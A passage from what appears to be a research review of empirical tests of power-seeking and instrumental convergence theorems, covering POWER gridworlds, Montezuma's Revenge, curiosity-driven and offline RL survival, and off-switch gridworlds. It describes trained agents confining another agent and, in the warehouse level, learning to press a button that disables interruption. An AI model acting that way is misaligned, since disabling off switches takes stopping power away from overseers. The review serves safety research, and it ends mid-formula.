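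A reader of the first post asked whether POWER could account for someone who gains by giving up options, such as a car buyer who publicly commits to a maximum price. The reply used the corridor as an example. The AI agent has to give up its freedom of movement to block the exit, and its POWER is higher when it is free to move than when it is blocking the exit. Having the option to block raises its POWER, but whether using that option is worthwhile depends on its reward function.

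This is the most interesting result in the series because it involves one agent restricting another, and nobody programmed it in. Assigning rewards to pairs of positions probably contributes to it too. The AI agent's reward depends on where both agents are, so being able to hold the human agent in place gives the AI agent some control over one of the two positions that determine its reward. If rewards depended only on an agent's own cell, trapping the human agent would mainly keep it out of the way, which is less valuable.

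Harris and Suo were surprised that the blocking pattern appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, but they did not publish the data. POWER is an average over a continuous range of reward functions and changes smoothly with γ, so it cannot jump. But it could rise steeply, or the highest value on the map could move from one cell to another. A threshold above 0.9 makes sense for a maze of this size because blocking uses up the AI agent's moves now for a benefit that arrives later. A reward ten steps away keeps only 35% of its value at γ = 0.9, compared with 90% at γ = 0.99.

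### Whether this is evidence for instrumental convergence

The maps show how valuable each state would be on average to an agent whose goal is unknown. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns what agents with different goals will do, so Harris and Suo claim too much when they call their results "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis" in the summary that opens the series.

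The distinction matters even for optimal agents. In the one-agent maze, an optimal agent with γ close to 1 walks to the cell with the highest reward and stays there. The rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, so each of the 31 cells is equally likely to have the highest. The agent therefore settles in the most central cell about 3% of the time, as often as in any given dead end. The maps also have no terminal states, so they do not test the theorems' best-known prediction, which concerns survival.

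Two comment threads on the first post suggest experiments that would come closer. One reader asked whether babies would have more power than adults under this definition, since every decision in a finite life closes off options. The reply accepted the reasoning and proposed testing it with a "death" state that the agent enters after a fixed number of turns. Another reader asked how POWER applies to a machine that is very good at making paperclips and useless for anything else. The reply predicted that the machine would first move to states with high POWER, then use up all that POWER reaching its goal, and suggested checking this by plotting POWER along an agent's path. Under uniform rewards POWER cannot fall below 1/2, even in a terminal state, but a rise and fall would still be visible. In a maze, the test would need a baseline, because many of the shortest routes between two random cells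 go through the middle.

Another limitation is that all the published maps draw rewards from a uniform distribution. Harris and Suo note that real-world rewards are sparser and often follow a power law, and they suggest trying other distributions. For a single agent, the main pattern would probably hold. Suppose one cell chosen at random gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. A very short-sighted agent then has a POWER of about 4/31 at a three-way junction, 3/31 in a corridor and 2/31 in a dead end, and a far-sighted agent has the most POWER in the cells with the shortest average distance to all the others. The ordering is the same as with uniform rewards, but the gaps between junctions and dead ends are proportionally larger. The two-agent correlations are less certain to hold, since they depend on rewarding pairs of positions and on the order in which the agents plan.

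The maps are even less direct evidence about trained networks, because every policy used to compute them is optimal for its situation. A network trained by trial and error in the same maze might never discover that it can block the corridor.

Harris and Suo are more careful at the end of the series than at the start. They describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, far short of a comprehensive study. They ran hundreds of experiments and published only a handful, so readers cannot tell how typical the published mazes are. They think the negative correlation is fairly robust but say they could be wrong. They also caution against treating it as a test of instrumental convergence in general. For example, two friends building things together in Minecraft might have positively correlated POWER overall and still compete for a particular block of gold.

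The corridor result seems to show that an agent with no interest in harming another can gain from being able to confine it. The one-agent maps are best read as confirming that POWER matches ordinary intuitions about which positions in a maze are good.

### POWERplay

Ten days after the third post, Gladstone AI released POWERplay, the code behind the experiments. It lets a researcher define an environment in Python, estimate POWER for one or two agents, and reproduce any figure in the series. Harris hoped that a capable graduate student could start reproducing the results within an hour and have new ones within a week. The third post lists topics they could study, including different reward distributions, more realistic physical interactions, the sharp change at high γ, and the choice of placeholder policy.

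Little published work seems to address these questions. LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)* index page lists the release of 24 October 2022 with no comments, and the adjacent item in Harris's own list of posts covers a different subject, tasks on which larger language models perform worse. The two-agent results therefore have no known independent check, although the code makes one easy. The most useful test would repeat the maze experiment with rewards that depend only on each agent's own cell, and measure how much of the change between −0.32 and −0.45 remains when the agents can block each other.

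In *The Veto Variable*, Clark says that POWERplay turned incentives to seek power into a "measurable, reproducible quantity", and concludes that power-seeking is now "proven or measured" in the settings where proof and measurement are possible, including gridworlds. The first description is accurate, since anyone can rerun the code and get the same maps. The conclusion blurs the difference between an incentive and behaviour, because POWERplay computes the value of a position and the published maps do not record what an agent does there. Clark adds that reward may not be what trained policies optimise, a caution he takes from Turner, and that whether advanced systems internally treat shutdown as undesirable is an open question. His own experiments use language models instead of gridworlds, and test whether the models can derive his argument about human oversight from its premises.

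## Montezuma's Revenge: a prediction for Atari agents

Atari games are too large for the exact solutions used in the maze experiments. Turner and Tadepalli made a prediction for one game, Montezuma's Revenge, by reasoning about what training could lead an agent to do. Their analysis combines proofs about idealised agents with informal arguments about real learning algorithms. They did not train any agents on sampled reward functions.

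### The game

In Montezuma's Revenge (1984), the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first level has 24 rooms, some behind locked doors. The player starts in a room with one key and needs it to get out. Agents see only the room they are in. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that they therefore keep encountering unfamiliar images as they progress.

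The game awards points for picking up items, opening doors and finishing the level, but not for getting closer to any of these. Even with the best play, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, 2018). DQN explores only by taking occasional random actions, which rarely lead it to the first key, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites a score of 0 for a DQN agent after 200 million frames of play.

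### Counting actions and counting outcomes

At the start of the game the agent can go up, down, left or right, or jump. If each of these five actions has its own reward and the agent picks the highest, going down is best in only a fifth of the possible reward orderings, so at least four times as many orderings favour some other action. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same result for a simple learning algorithm that has 100 trials to find the best of the five. The proof works because the learner is likely to try every action. If it explores on 10% of trials, the chance that it never tries the best action is at most 8%.

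They then consider a case where the agent dies unless it goes down. Counting actions still favours the other four, but counting outcomes favours going down, because the agent can reach later rooms only if it survives the first step. The action count applies to reward functions that depend only on the agent's first action, so survival doesn't affect the reward. Most reward functions that depend on where the agent ends up favour staying alive.

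A very short-sighted agent trained with random rewards for button presses could therefore die most of the time without contradicting the theorems. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes. They also consider it less useful in practice, since people usually want to direct an agent towards a result.

### Counting final screens

Turner and Tadepalli assign an arbitrary reward to every possible game screen, and the agent receives only the reward for the screen it sees at step 1,000. An ideal agent plays to reach whichever attainable screen has the highest reward.

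The reachable screens fall into two sets. The "leave" set contains screens that can appear only if the agent has left the first room, and the "stay" set contains the rest. An agent that leaves, comes back and waits can finish on a screen that it could have produced without leaving. That screen is in the "stay" set, so the division understates how often the agent leaves.

The "leave" set is much larger because it includes the other rooms, more combinations of items and more possible scores. If it has L screens and the "stay" set has S, then for any reward function, leaving is best for at least L/S (rounded down to a whole number) times as many permutations as staying. Turner and Tadepalli do not estimate the ratio. With invented numbers of 1,000 "stay" screens and 100,500 "leave" screens, the factor would be 100, so leaving would be best for at least 99% of permutations.

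This result has two weaknesses as a prediction about trained agents. The ideal agent is far more capable than any real algorithm, since an exhaustive search over 1,000 steps with five actions would cover about 10⁶⁹⁹ sequences. The proof also assumes a deterministic game, although Turner and Tadepalli expect similar reasoning to work with randomness.

In this count, two screens that differ only in the score are also separate outcomes with unrelated rewards. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that most such reward functions would look like random noise to a person. Nobody would choose one as a training objective.

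### Rewards for items

The next reward function is closer to what a designer might write. It gives a fixed reward for each item the agent holds at the end, for example 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. Four numbers now define the function, one each for keys, swords, torches and amulets, and permuting it means reassigning those numbers among the item types.

Turner and Tadepalli consider an algorithm that can explore the first three rooms to the right of the starting room. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with one key. Exploring the other rooms also lets it finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. They assume that all the weights are positive and different. They reason that if the trained agent stays in the first room, keys must be worth more than swords, so swapping the two values will make it leave to get the sword. The algorithm is therefore retargetable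 away from the first room.

The conclusion holds, although the swap matters only for an agent that can get the sword but has not learned how to finish with both the sword and a key. Because the rewards add up, a sword and a key together are always worth more than a key alone, so an agent that finds the best available combination will leave under any positive weights.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for an ideal agent that can reach the whole level, at least three times as many permutations favour leaving as favour staying. The factor is three because the sword, the torch and the amulet can each replace the key as the most valuable item. The factor therefore depends on which items the agent can reach in 1,000 steps. Burda and colleagues describe the first episode in which one of their agents picked up the torch, after passing through 17 rooms. A shorter route may exist, but if the torch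 were out of reach, the factor would be two by the same argument.

### DQN and Go-Explore

Turner and Tadepalli argue that retargetability depends on how well an algorithm explores. If an agent never leaves the first room during training, rewards elsewhere cannot influence what it learns, so changing the value of a sword makes no difference to its behaviour. They claim that this is true of DQN, citing another group's report that it scores zero in the game. From this score they infer that DQN never picks up the key and so never sees any other item. Its training signal is then always zero, whatever values the items have.

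The claim that DQN agents would stay in the first room is probably right, but the inference from their zero score has a gap. The score shows that the trained agent does not collect the key, but the agent could still have found it during training. Burda and colleagues report that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the first room once every few million. At the usual four frames per step, 200 million frames is 50 million steps, enough for a random agent to find the key about a hundred times. A DQN agent would find it less often because it acts randomly only a small part of the time.

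Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, found that a modified DQN agent had visited two rooms after 50 million frames. DQN may therefore have trouble learning from rare successes, as well as achieving few of them. Ordinary algorithms also improve with more experience. In Burda and colleagues' experiments, PPO with no special help with exploration averaged 2,497 points, far more than an agent can score in the first room.

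Turner and Tadepalli's example of a highly retargetable algorithm is Go-Explore, which *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced. It works in two phases:

1. The algorithm builds an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar screens together. It repeatedly picks one, restores the saved state of the game, and takes random actions from there for up to 100 steps. Anything new goes into the archive.
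2. A neural network learns to reproduce the best sequences from the archive in a version of the game that includes some randomness.

Ordinary agents can forget how to get back to a promising place, or fail to reach it because their random actions get in the way. Go-Explore avoids both problems by restoring saved states. Turner and Tadepalli say only that algorithms like this are "probably good at exploring" when rewards depend on items, and that Go-Explore should therefore be even more retargetable. They did not test this prediction, but it is plausible. Someone could search the archive for the action sequence that ends with the most valuable items under a new set of weights, then train a network to reproduce it.

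Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, because a useful algorithm has to work on many tasks. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for being in the starting state and 0 everywhere else, any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put. If the reward of 1 is instead given for reaching the end of the game, only an algorithm that can learn to finish the game will change the agent's behaviour accordingly. They think the same is true of power-seeking in the real world. In their view, the agents of 2022 could not learn such complicated sequences of actions and so did not resist shutdown, but more capable agents might.

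Exploring well seems necessary for the prediction to apply, but a higher score in one game is weak evidence of general retargetability. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) raised Go-Explore's average score on Montezuma's Revenge from 43,791 to 1,731,645 by having the archive track game-specific details, such as the agent's position, its room and the keys it held. That made the algorithm much better at this game but no better at games where those details do not apply.

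### What exploration research found

Several groups had measured how far agents get in Montezuma's Revenge before Turner and Tadepalli wrote about it, and none of them was testing the theorems. Most added an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Bellemare and colleagues estimated how often the agent had seen similar screens and gave a larger bonus for rarer ones.

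Burda and colleagues used random network distillation (RND), which trains one network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The predictions are worse for unfamiliar screens, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus. Researchers were still using PPO with RND on this game in 2024, for example in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*.

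| Algorithm | Rooms reached | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Modified DQN, no bonus | 2 | Bellemare and colleagues |
| Modified DQN with a bonus | 15 | Bellemare and colleagues |
| PPO with RND, bonus only | more than 12; 21 in one run | Burda and colleagues |
| PPO with RND, bonus and game score | often 22; all 24 in one run | Burda and colleagues |

The DQN agents trained for 50 million frames, whereas most of the RND agents trained for almost 2 billion. Go-Explore got further in the game than any of them. Ecoffet and colleagues report that its first phase reached the end of the third level when the archive tracked game-specific details, though that phase produces a collection of action sequences, not a trained policy.

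These results support Turner and Tadepalli's claim that algorithms differ greatly in which outcomes they can discover, and that some discover almost everything on the first level. They do not show that most reward functions would lead an agent out of the first room. Every agent learned from the game's score, an exploration bonus or both. Each of these rewards leaving the first room, because the unfamiliar screens and most of the points are in other rooms.

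*Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (2020) comes closest to testing several rewards in this game. The agent first explores without any reward, and the researchers then use the data it collected to train policies for particular goals. One goal was to cross a certain room. In two of five runs with their method, and in all five with RND, the trained agent first went to a different room to get an extra key, then came back and opened another door. The researchers count this as a failure because the agent did not take the shortest path, though it could pass for gathering resources. A handful of hand-picked goals is too few to support conclusions about most reward functions.

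Ecoffet and colleagues came closer to testing retargeting, though in a different environment. They rewarded a simulated robot arm only for placing an object on one of four shelves, and repeated the training with each shelf as the target. Two of the shelves were behind latched doors. Go-Explore learned to put the object on the chosen shelf in 99% of trials, while PPO never found the reward in a billion frames. Changing the reward therefore changed the outcome for an algorithm that explored well. But no shelf gives the robot more options than the others, so the experiment does not test whether agents seek power.

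To test the prediction directly in Montezuma's Revenge, researchers would draw many sets of item values, train several agents on each, and record whether each agent had left the first room by step 1,000. They would also need to train agents on the exploration bonus alone, because the bonus might lead agents out of the room whatever the items were worth.

Burda and colleagues observed one failure to keep options open. The first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each works only once, and the last room is behind two doors. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors closed, even though opening them would earn points immediately. RND agents rarely did this, although saving the keys would have been instrumentally useful. The agents often reached 22 of the 24 rooms, so a failure to find rooms does not explain the behavior. Burda and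 colleagues suggest that the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh the points the agent could get by using them.

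## Survival in agents trained without the true score

An agent that plays an Atari game well usually stays alive, but this is weak evidence for instrumental convergence, because most scores go up the longer the player lasts. Agents trained without the true score would provide better evidence. Two studies, neither designed to test the theorems, trained neural networks in this way and found that they still survived. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents only for encountering things they could not predict. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on recorded data in which they had replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the reverse of the true values.

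Both groups also had to decide how training should treat an agent's death. That choice can determine whether an agent survives, whatever else its reward contains.

### How training scores a death

In the theorems, death is a state like any other, and each reward function gives it a reward that the agent then collects forever.

In most training code, the environment sends an end-of-episode signal, often called "done", when the player dies. A learning algorithm such as DQN normally estimates the value of a step by adding its reward to the discounted value of the next state. When the algorithm receives the signal, it leaves out the next state's value, so everything after death is worth zero.

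Suppose a far-sighted agent can settle in any of three safe states or die. If death has its own reward, drawn from the same distribution as the others, then each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Survival is therefore optimal for 3/4 of reward functions, as in the counting argument for the theorems. If death ends the episode at zero, survival is optimal whenever at least one safe state has a positive reward. With rewards drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, all three are negative one time in eight, so survival is optimal for 7/8 of reward functions. Changing the range of the rewards changes the answer again:

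| How death is scored | Range of the safe states' rewards | Reward functions for which survival is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Its own random reward | Any, if death's reward has the same range | 75% |
| Zero | −1 to 1 | 87.5% |
| Zero | −1.5 to 0.5 | 57.8% |
| Zero | 0 to 1 | 100% |
| Zero | −1 to 0 | 0% |

When death is worth zero and all other rewards are positive, survival is optimal whether the agent has one safe state or a thousand. When the other rewards can be positive or negative, the number of safe states matters, but the theorems' count is still wrong. With nine safe states, survival is optimal for 90% of reward functions if death has its own reward and for 99.8% if death is worth zero.

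The permutation argument does not apply when death's reward is fixed at zero, because swapping it with a safe state's reward would give death a reward of its own, which this kind of training code does not allow. Adding a constant to all the other rewards can also change the optimal policy, which would not happen if death's reward rose by the same amount. For example, adding 1 to rewards between −1 and 0 changes the optimal policy from dying at once to never dying, although the ranking of the safe states stays the same.

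An experimenter could easily make this mistake, because drawing rewards uniformly from 0 to 1 is a natural choice and the "done" signal is a standard part of training. Together they would make survival optimal for every reward function in any environment where the agent can stay alive, and the experiment would seem to strongly confirm the theorems. Adding a one-off penalty for dying does not solve the problem, because its effect depends on the other rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward of −0.1 per step adds up to −10 over an endless life, so death would still be the better choice if the penalty were smaller than 10.

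Researchers in imitation learning, which trains agents to copy an expert, ran into the same problem before Turner and colleagues published their theorems. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network called a discriminator learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. It gives each action a number D between 0 and 1, which is higher if the action looks more like the expert's, and a formula turns D into the agent's reward. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, while another, log D, is always negative.

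*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes survival bias, in which positive rewards encourage the agent to prolong the episode even in a task it should finish, and termination bias, in which negative rewards encourage it to end the episode even by failing. The paper recommends reward functions that can take either sign. The three-state example suggests that this reduces the bias but does not remove it, since a range of −1 to 1 still gives 87.5% instead of 75%.

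*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) adds an explicit absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for that state as it does for any other. If that reward is r and the discount factor is γ, ending the episode adds γr/(1 − γ) to the reward for the last action. Training was much less stable when it used this formula directly than when the algorithm learned the state's value step by step. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains that the change removes a bias towards avoiding the absorbing state in survival tasks and a bias towards entering it in goal-reaching tasks, but requires people to modify their environments to include the extra state.

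This fix treats death as the theorems do. Anyone testing the theorems on trained agents could do the same by keeping death as a state and drawing its reward along with those of the other states.

### Curiosity

Burda and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, using a reward based on prediction error. One network converts each screen into a shorter list of numbers, called features. A second network takes the current screen and the agent's action and predicts the features of the next screen. The reward is the squared difference between the predicted and actual features. The second network keeps learning as the agent plays, so familiar situations gradually stop being rewarding.

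"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compared four kinds of features for the agent to predict. Raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Features from a network with fixed random weights did surprisingly well, and so did "inverse dynamics" features, which come from a network trained to work out which action the agent took between two screens. Features from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, performed reasonably well but were somewhat unstable.

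The curiosity reward is a squared error, so it is never negative. With the "done" signal in place, an agent that died would have lost all its future curiosity reward, and survival would have been optimal for the trivial reason described above. Burda and colleagues recognised this and removed the signal to separate what an agent gains by exploring from what it gains from the death signal. They point out that in some games, such as Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score, while negative rewards would make the agent end the game as fast as it could.

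Without a signal that the game has ended, the first screen of the next game is simply the state that follows death. Burda and colleagues write that death is then "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents still avoided dying, which they attribute to the restart. Dying returns the player to the beginning of the game, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well, so it earns little reward until it gets back to less familiar territory. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern, and running out of lives restores the intact wall.

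The study covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a simulated four-legged "ant", a juggling task, a version of Pong with both paddles under the agent's control, and two 3D mazes. Burda and colleagues used the game score only to evaluate the agents. Agents with inverse dynamics features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Behaviour varied a lot between environments:

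| Environment | What the curious agents did |
|---|---|
| Breakout | Scored points and tried to stay alive |
| Super Mario Bros. | Found 11 levels, discovered secret rooms and defeated bosses, when training on 2,048 copies of the game at once |
| Pong against the computer | Played longer and longer games while the score levelled off |
| Pong with both paddles | Kept rallies going until the game emulator malfunctioned |
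| Juggling | Learned to intercept and hit the balls |
| Atlantis and Ice Hockey | Scored poorly, because the score was unrelated to exploration or the agent explored badly |

In some games, curiosity-driven agents did worse than random ones, and in a few they seemed to minimise the score. In Pong, curiosity diverged from winning because the agent was maximising the number of times the ball bounced and had no incentive to win points.

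There is less evidence about survival than about scores. Burda and colleagues state that the agents avoid dying, and they plot average episode lengths for eight Atari games, but they do not report how often agents died or compare this with a baseline. Episode length is a rough substitute for that measure, because episodes also got longer in Pong, where agents cannot die.

Turner and colleagues cite the curiosity study to support their claim that avoiding death in Atari games is instrumental for optimising curiosity. The study does support it. The agents got no direct reward for staying alive, and death was not automatically worth zero, so survival was useful to them only as a means to something else. They were also trained networks rather than exact solutions.

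The study is a limited test of the theorems, though. It covers only one goal, curiosity, which is unusually favourable to survival because new things in these games mostly lie deeper in the game. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is partly because game designers lead players through a series of new challenges. The curiosity reward also changes as the predictor learns, whereas the theorems assume a fixed reward function.

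The restart creates a bigger gap between the theorems and these games. In the theorems, death matters because the agent can never leave it, but in these games the player comes back and can reach everything it could before. An agent that cared only about its long-run average reward would therefore lose nothing by dying, so the theorems that assume γ = 1 don't imply that it would avoid death. A less patient agent has a reason to avoid death because dying wastes time. The study shows that trained agents will avoid such a delay, but not whether they avoid losing options permanently.

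The result also depends on the restart being predictable. Prediction error has a known weakness as a reward. To demonstrate it, Burda and colleagues put a television in one of the mazes and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. No predictor can learn which channel will come up next, so changing the channel is always rewarding. The television drastically slowed the agents' progress towards the goal, although some eventually learned to reach it consistently. If each death had sent the player to a randomly chosen level, dying would have worked like changing the channel, and a curious agent might have sought it out. Burda and colleagues did not try this, but it would be a simple way to check their explanation.

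### Learning from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded experience, without letting it act in the environment. The main difficulty is that the agent may overestimate actions that the recordings rarely include, and it cannot try them to correct the error. Most offline algorithms therefore make pessimistic estimates, typically by subtracting a penalty from each action's estimated value, with a larger penalty where the data are sparser. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the resulting policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value might be high. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts this with the optimism used in ordinary training, which encourages agents to leave the situations they already know.

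Li and colleagues made three versions of standard datasets, replacing the reward for each recorded step with zero in the first, a random number between 0 and 1 in the second, and the negative of the true reward in the third. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, and IQL and CQL are popular in practice. The decision transformer is a sequence model with no built-in pessimism, which chooses actions to match a desired total reward.

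The clearest results involve a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, which must move forward as fast as possible. An episode ends when it falls or after 1,000 steps. The table shows the average number of steps per episode for agents trained with ATAC. The "random" recordings come from an untrained policy, the "medium" ones from a partly trained policy, and the "mixed" ones from many policies of varying quality. "Copying" means behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions and ignores rewards.

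| Recordings | In the recordings | Copying | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22 | 93 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Medium | 457 | 541 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Mixed | 197 | 345 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |

On the medium recordings, agents trained on the wrong rewards did better at the actual task than agents trained on the true one. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, they scored between 91 and 94, compared with 85 for agents trained on the true reward and 44 for the behavior in the recordings. On the mixed recordings, agents trained on the wrong rewards stayed upright for about 900 steps but were much worse at moving forward, and scored only 48 to 77, compared with 101 for agents trained on the true reward.

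Other algorithms were less robust. CQL agents trained on recordings of an expert hopper fell after 19 steps on average when the rewards were set to zero, compared with 907 steps with the true reward. IQL agents trained on the random recordings with random or negated rewards lasted 12 or 13 steps, fewer than the untrained policy that produced the data. Decision transformers were mostly insensitive to the reward.

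### Why the hopper stays up

Li and colleagues attribute these results to pessimism combined with a bias in the data. They illustrate this in a gridworld with lava and a key, which is the goal. Recordings in which the agent touched the lava stopped early, while the others ran to the time limit, and the agent could stay at the key indefinitely. They computed a policy with pessimistic value iteration, which starts from low estimates and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as an action is recorded more often, in proportion to 1/√n for n recordings. Recordings that stopped early get the lowest value estimates because they contain no later data to replace the low starting estimates. All three wrong rewards produced the same policy, which reached the key, whereas copying the data failed.

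"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward in its data while never ending up in situations the data do not cover. The paper calls this tendency a "survival instinct", where survival means staying within the data. If every way of staying within the data is good for the real task, the agent will do well whatever rewards it is given. Hopper recordings have this property because a fall cuts the recording short, so longer recordings tend to have higher scores.

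This explanation has little to do with keeping options open, as the zero-reward case shows. If every state has zero reward, every policy is optimal and permuting the rewards changes nothing, so the theorems predict no preference between standing and falling. The agents' preference for standing must therefore come from the pessimism. The random rewards also differ from the theorems' random reward functions, because Li and colleagues drew a separate number for each recorded step. Averaging over many similar steps gives the network something close to a constant reward of 0.5.

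The negated reward is the most surprising case, because the hopper's true reward includes 1 point for each step that it stays up. Negating it penalises standing, so if falling ended the episode with no further reward or penalty, the best plan would usually be to fall immediately. But Li and colleagues had removed the recorded falls from the hopper data when they used the wrong rewards. They explain that a recorded fall acts as an absorbing state, so an agent could stay within the data by falling over. The hopper avoided falling partly because its data contained no falls.

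They checked the effect of this change by removing the falls and training on the true reward, and reported that ATAC and PSPI gave similar results either way. Their figures roughly support this for the medium and mixed recordings, but not for the random recordings, where ATAC's average rose from 79 steps to 567 and PSPI's from 99 to 517. Removing the falls therefore accounts for most of the apparent advantage of the wrong rewards in the first row of the table. This fits their theory, but it makes the comparison with the true reward less striking than it first appears.

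Two other sets of tasks support the view that the agents are staying within their data rather than avoiding death. One uses the halfcheetah, another simulated robot, whose episodes never end early, so every recording has the same length. Agents trained on these recordings with wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying the data. CQL agents trained on the medium recordings scored about 43 with any of the wrong rewards and 57 with the true one.

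The other set has 15 robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object, from the Meta-World benchmark. Li and colleagues changed the environment so that an episode ended when the arm succeeded, and marked success as a state that lasts forever. Failed attempts stopped after 500 steps. ATAC and PSPI agents trained on the wrong rewards generally did at least as well as copying. In these tasks the "survival instinct" led the agents to *end* the episode, because the ending was the only state in the data where an agent could stay. Li and colleagues note that without the marking, all recordings would be 500 steps long and the bias would generally disappear.

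Editing the data can also change what the agents avoid. In a separate experiment on 16 driving and navigation tasks, Li and colleagues deleted every recorded step that broke a safety rule and then ran ATAC and PSPI as usual. ATAC kept violations within the allowed limit in 9 tasks. The best specialised safety algorithm for each task did so in 7, despite using the full dataset and being given the limit. Both approaches did badly on most of the tasks that involve driving in circles.

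Li and colleagues never trained the agents on the true score, but they used it to choose how pessimistic the reported agents would be. For each dataset and type of reward, they picked the degree of pessimism that got the best true score. The final results come from new training runs, which guards against settings that scored well by luck. The difference was large in one case, where PSPI agents trained with random rewards on a mixture of medium and expert hopper recordings scored 101 during tuning and 59 in the final runs.

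The basic observation has some independent support. Shin, Dragan and Brown had seen another offline algorithm do well on the same robot tasks with zero or random rewards, which Li and colleagues learned after submitting their paper. There seems to be no direct replication or rebuttal from 2025 or 2026. The two recent accounts of pessimism mentioned above both describe it as keeping agents close to their data, but neither re-examines the hopper experiments.

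Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to measure how much of its performance depends on the reward. The same control would help in any test of shutdown avoidance. If an offline agent's training data contain no shutdowns, it may avoid the off switch only because the switch is unfamiliar. If the data contain many shutdowns and mark them as lasting states, a pessimistic agent may enter one.

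## Gridworlds with an off switch

The Atari and hopper agents could avoid dying, but nobody was trying to switch them off. Several research groups have built gridworlds in which something can stop the agent and the agent can prevent it. None of the groups designed these experiments to test the theorems. Two of the studies came out before 2021, and the later ones test ways of making agents accept being stopped. The evidence relevant to instrumental convergence is the behaviour of the ordinary agent that each study includes for comparison.

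### A corridor with an interruption tile

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents a set of small environments that each illustrate one safety problem. In the off-switch environment, the agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal. The only route goes through a narrow corridor containing a tile that has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent. An interrupted agent stays on the tile until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by stepping on a button, but this makes its route longer.

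Researchers still use the level to test agents built on language models, for example in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). The second paper gives the route lengths as 8 steps without the button and 12 with it. Reaching the goal earns 50, and every step subtracts 1, including steps spent stuck on the tile. The direct route therefore earns 42 if the agent gets through and −100 if it does not, an average of −29. The route via the button always earns 38. Pressing the button would earn more on average even if the chance of interruption were only 3%.

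Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. They scored safety with a second function that the agent never sees. This function equals the reward in episodes without an interruption. The direct route scores 42 on this measure and the button route scores 38.

Leike and colleagues trained neural networks with two algorithms. A2C (advantage actor-critic) adjusts a policy using the rewards that policy collects. Rainbow, an extension of DQN, estimates the value of each action and can learn from experience collected by a different policy. The researchers ran each algorithm 20 times for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow learned to ignore the interruptions. The paper describes this result in words and learning curves but gives no rate of button presses.

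The difference comes from how the two algorithms learn from an interruption. Suppose the agent on the tile tries to go left, towards the goal, and the program overrides this with "up", which leaves it where it is. Rainbow records the action as "up", so its estimate for "left" comes only from the episodes in which going left worked. Because it values each state by the best action available there, the interrupted episodes never make the corridor look worse. A2C learns from the returns its own behaviour produced, which include the interrupted episodes. If the program had recorded "left" instead, Rainbow's estimate would have averaged successes and failures, and the detour to the button would have looked worthwhile. Leike and colleagues point out that the result depends on recording the imposed action, which required a small change to their code. Orseau and Armstrong had predicted in 2016 that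 algorithms of Rainbow's type would be indifferent to interruptions if the program recorded them this way.

Both networks had the same incentive to disable the off switch, but only one learned to do so. An optimal policy for the real environment presses the button that disables the switch, so this is a clear case in which a prediction about optimal policies fails for a trained one. The other network did not learn to press the button because its algorithm learns the values of a world without interruptions, not because the algorithm is too weak to find the button.

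### Penalising changes in ability

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Turner later made this work a chapter of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. The agent receives the reward

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

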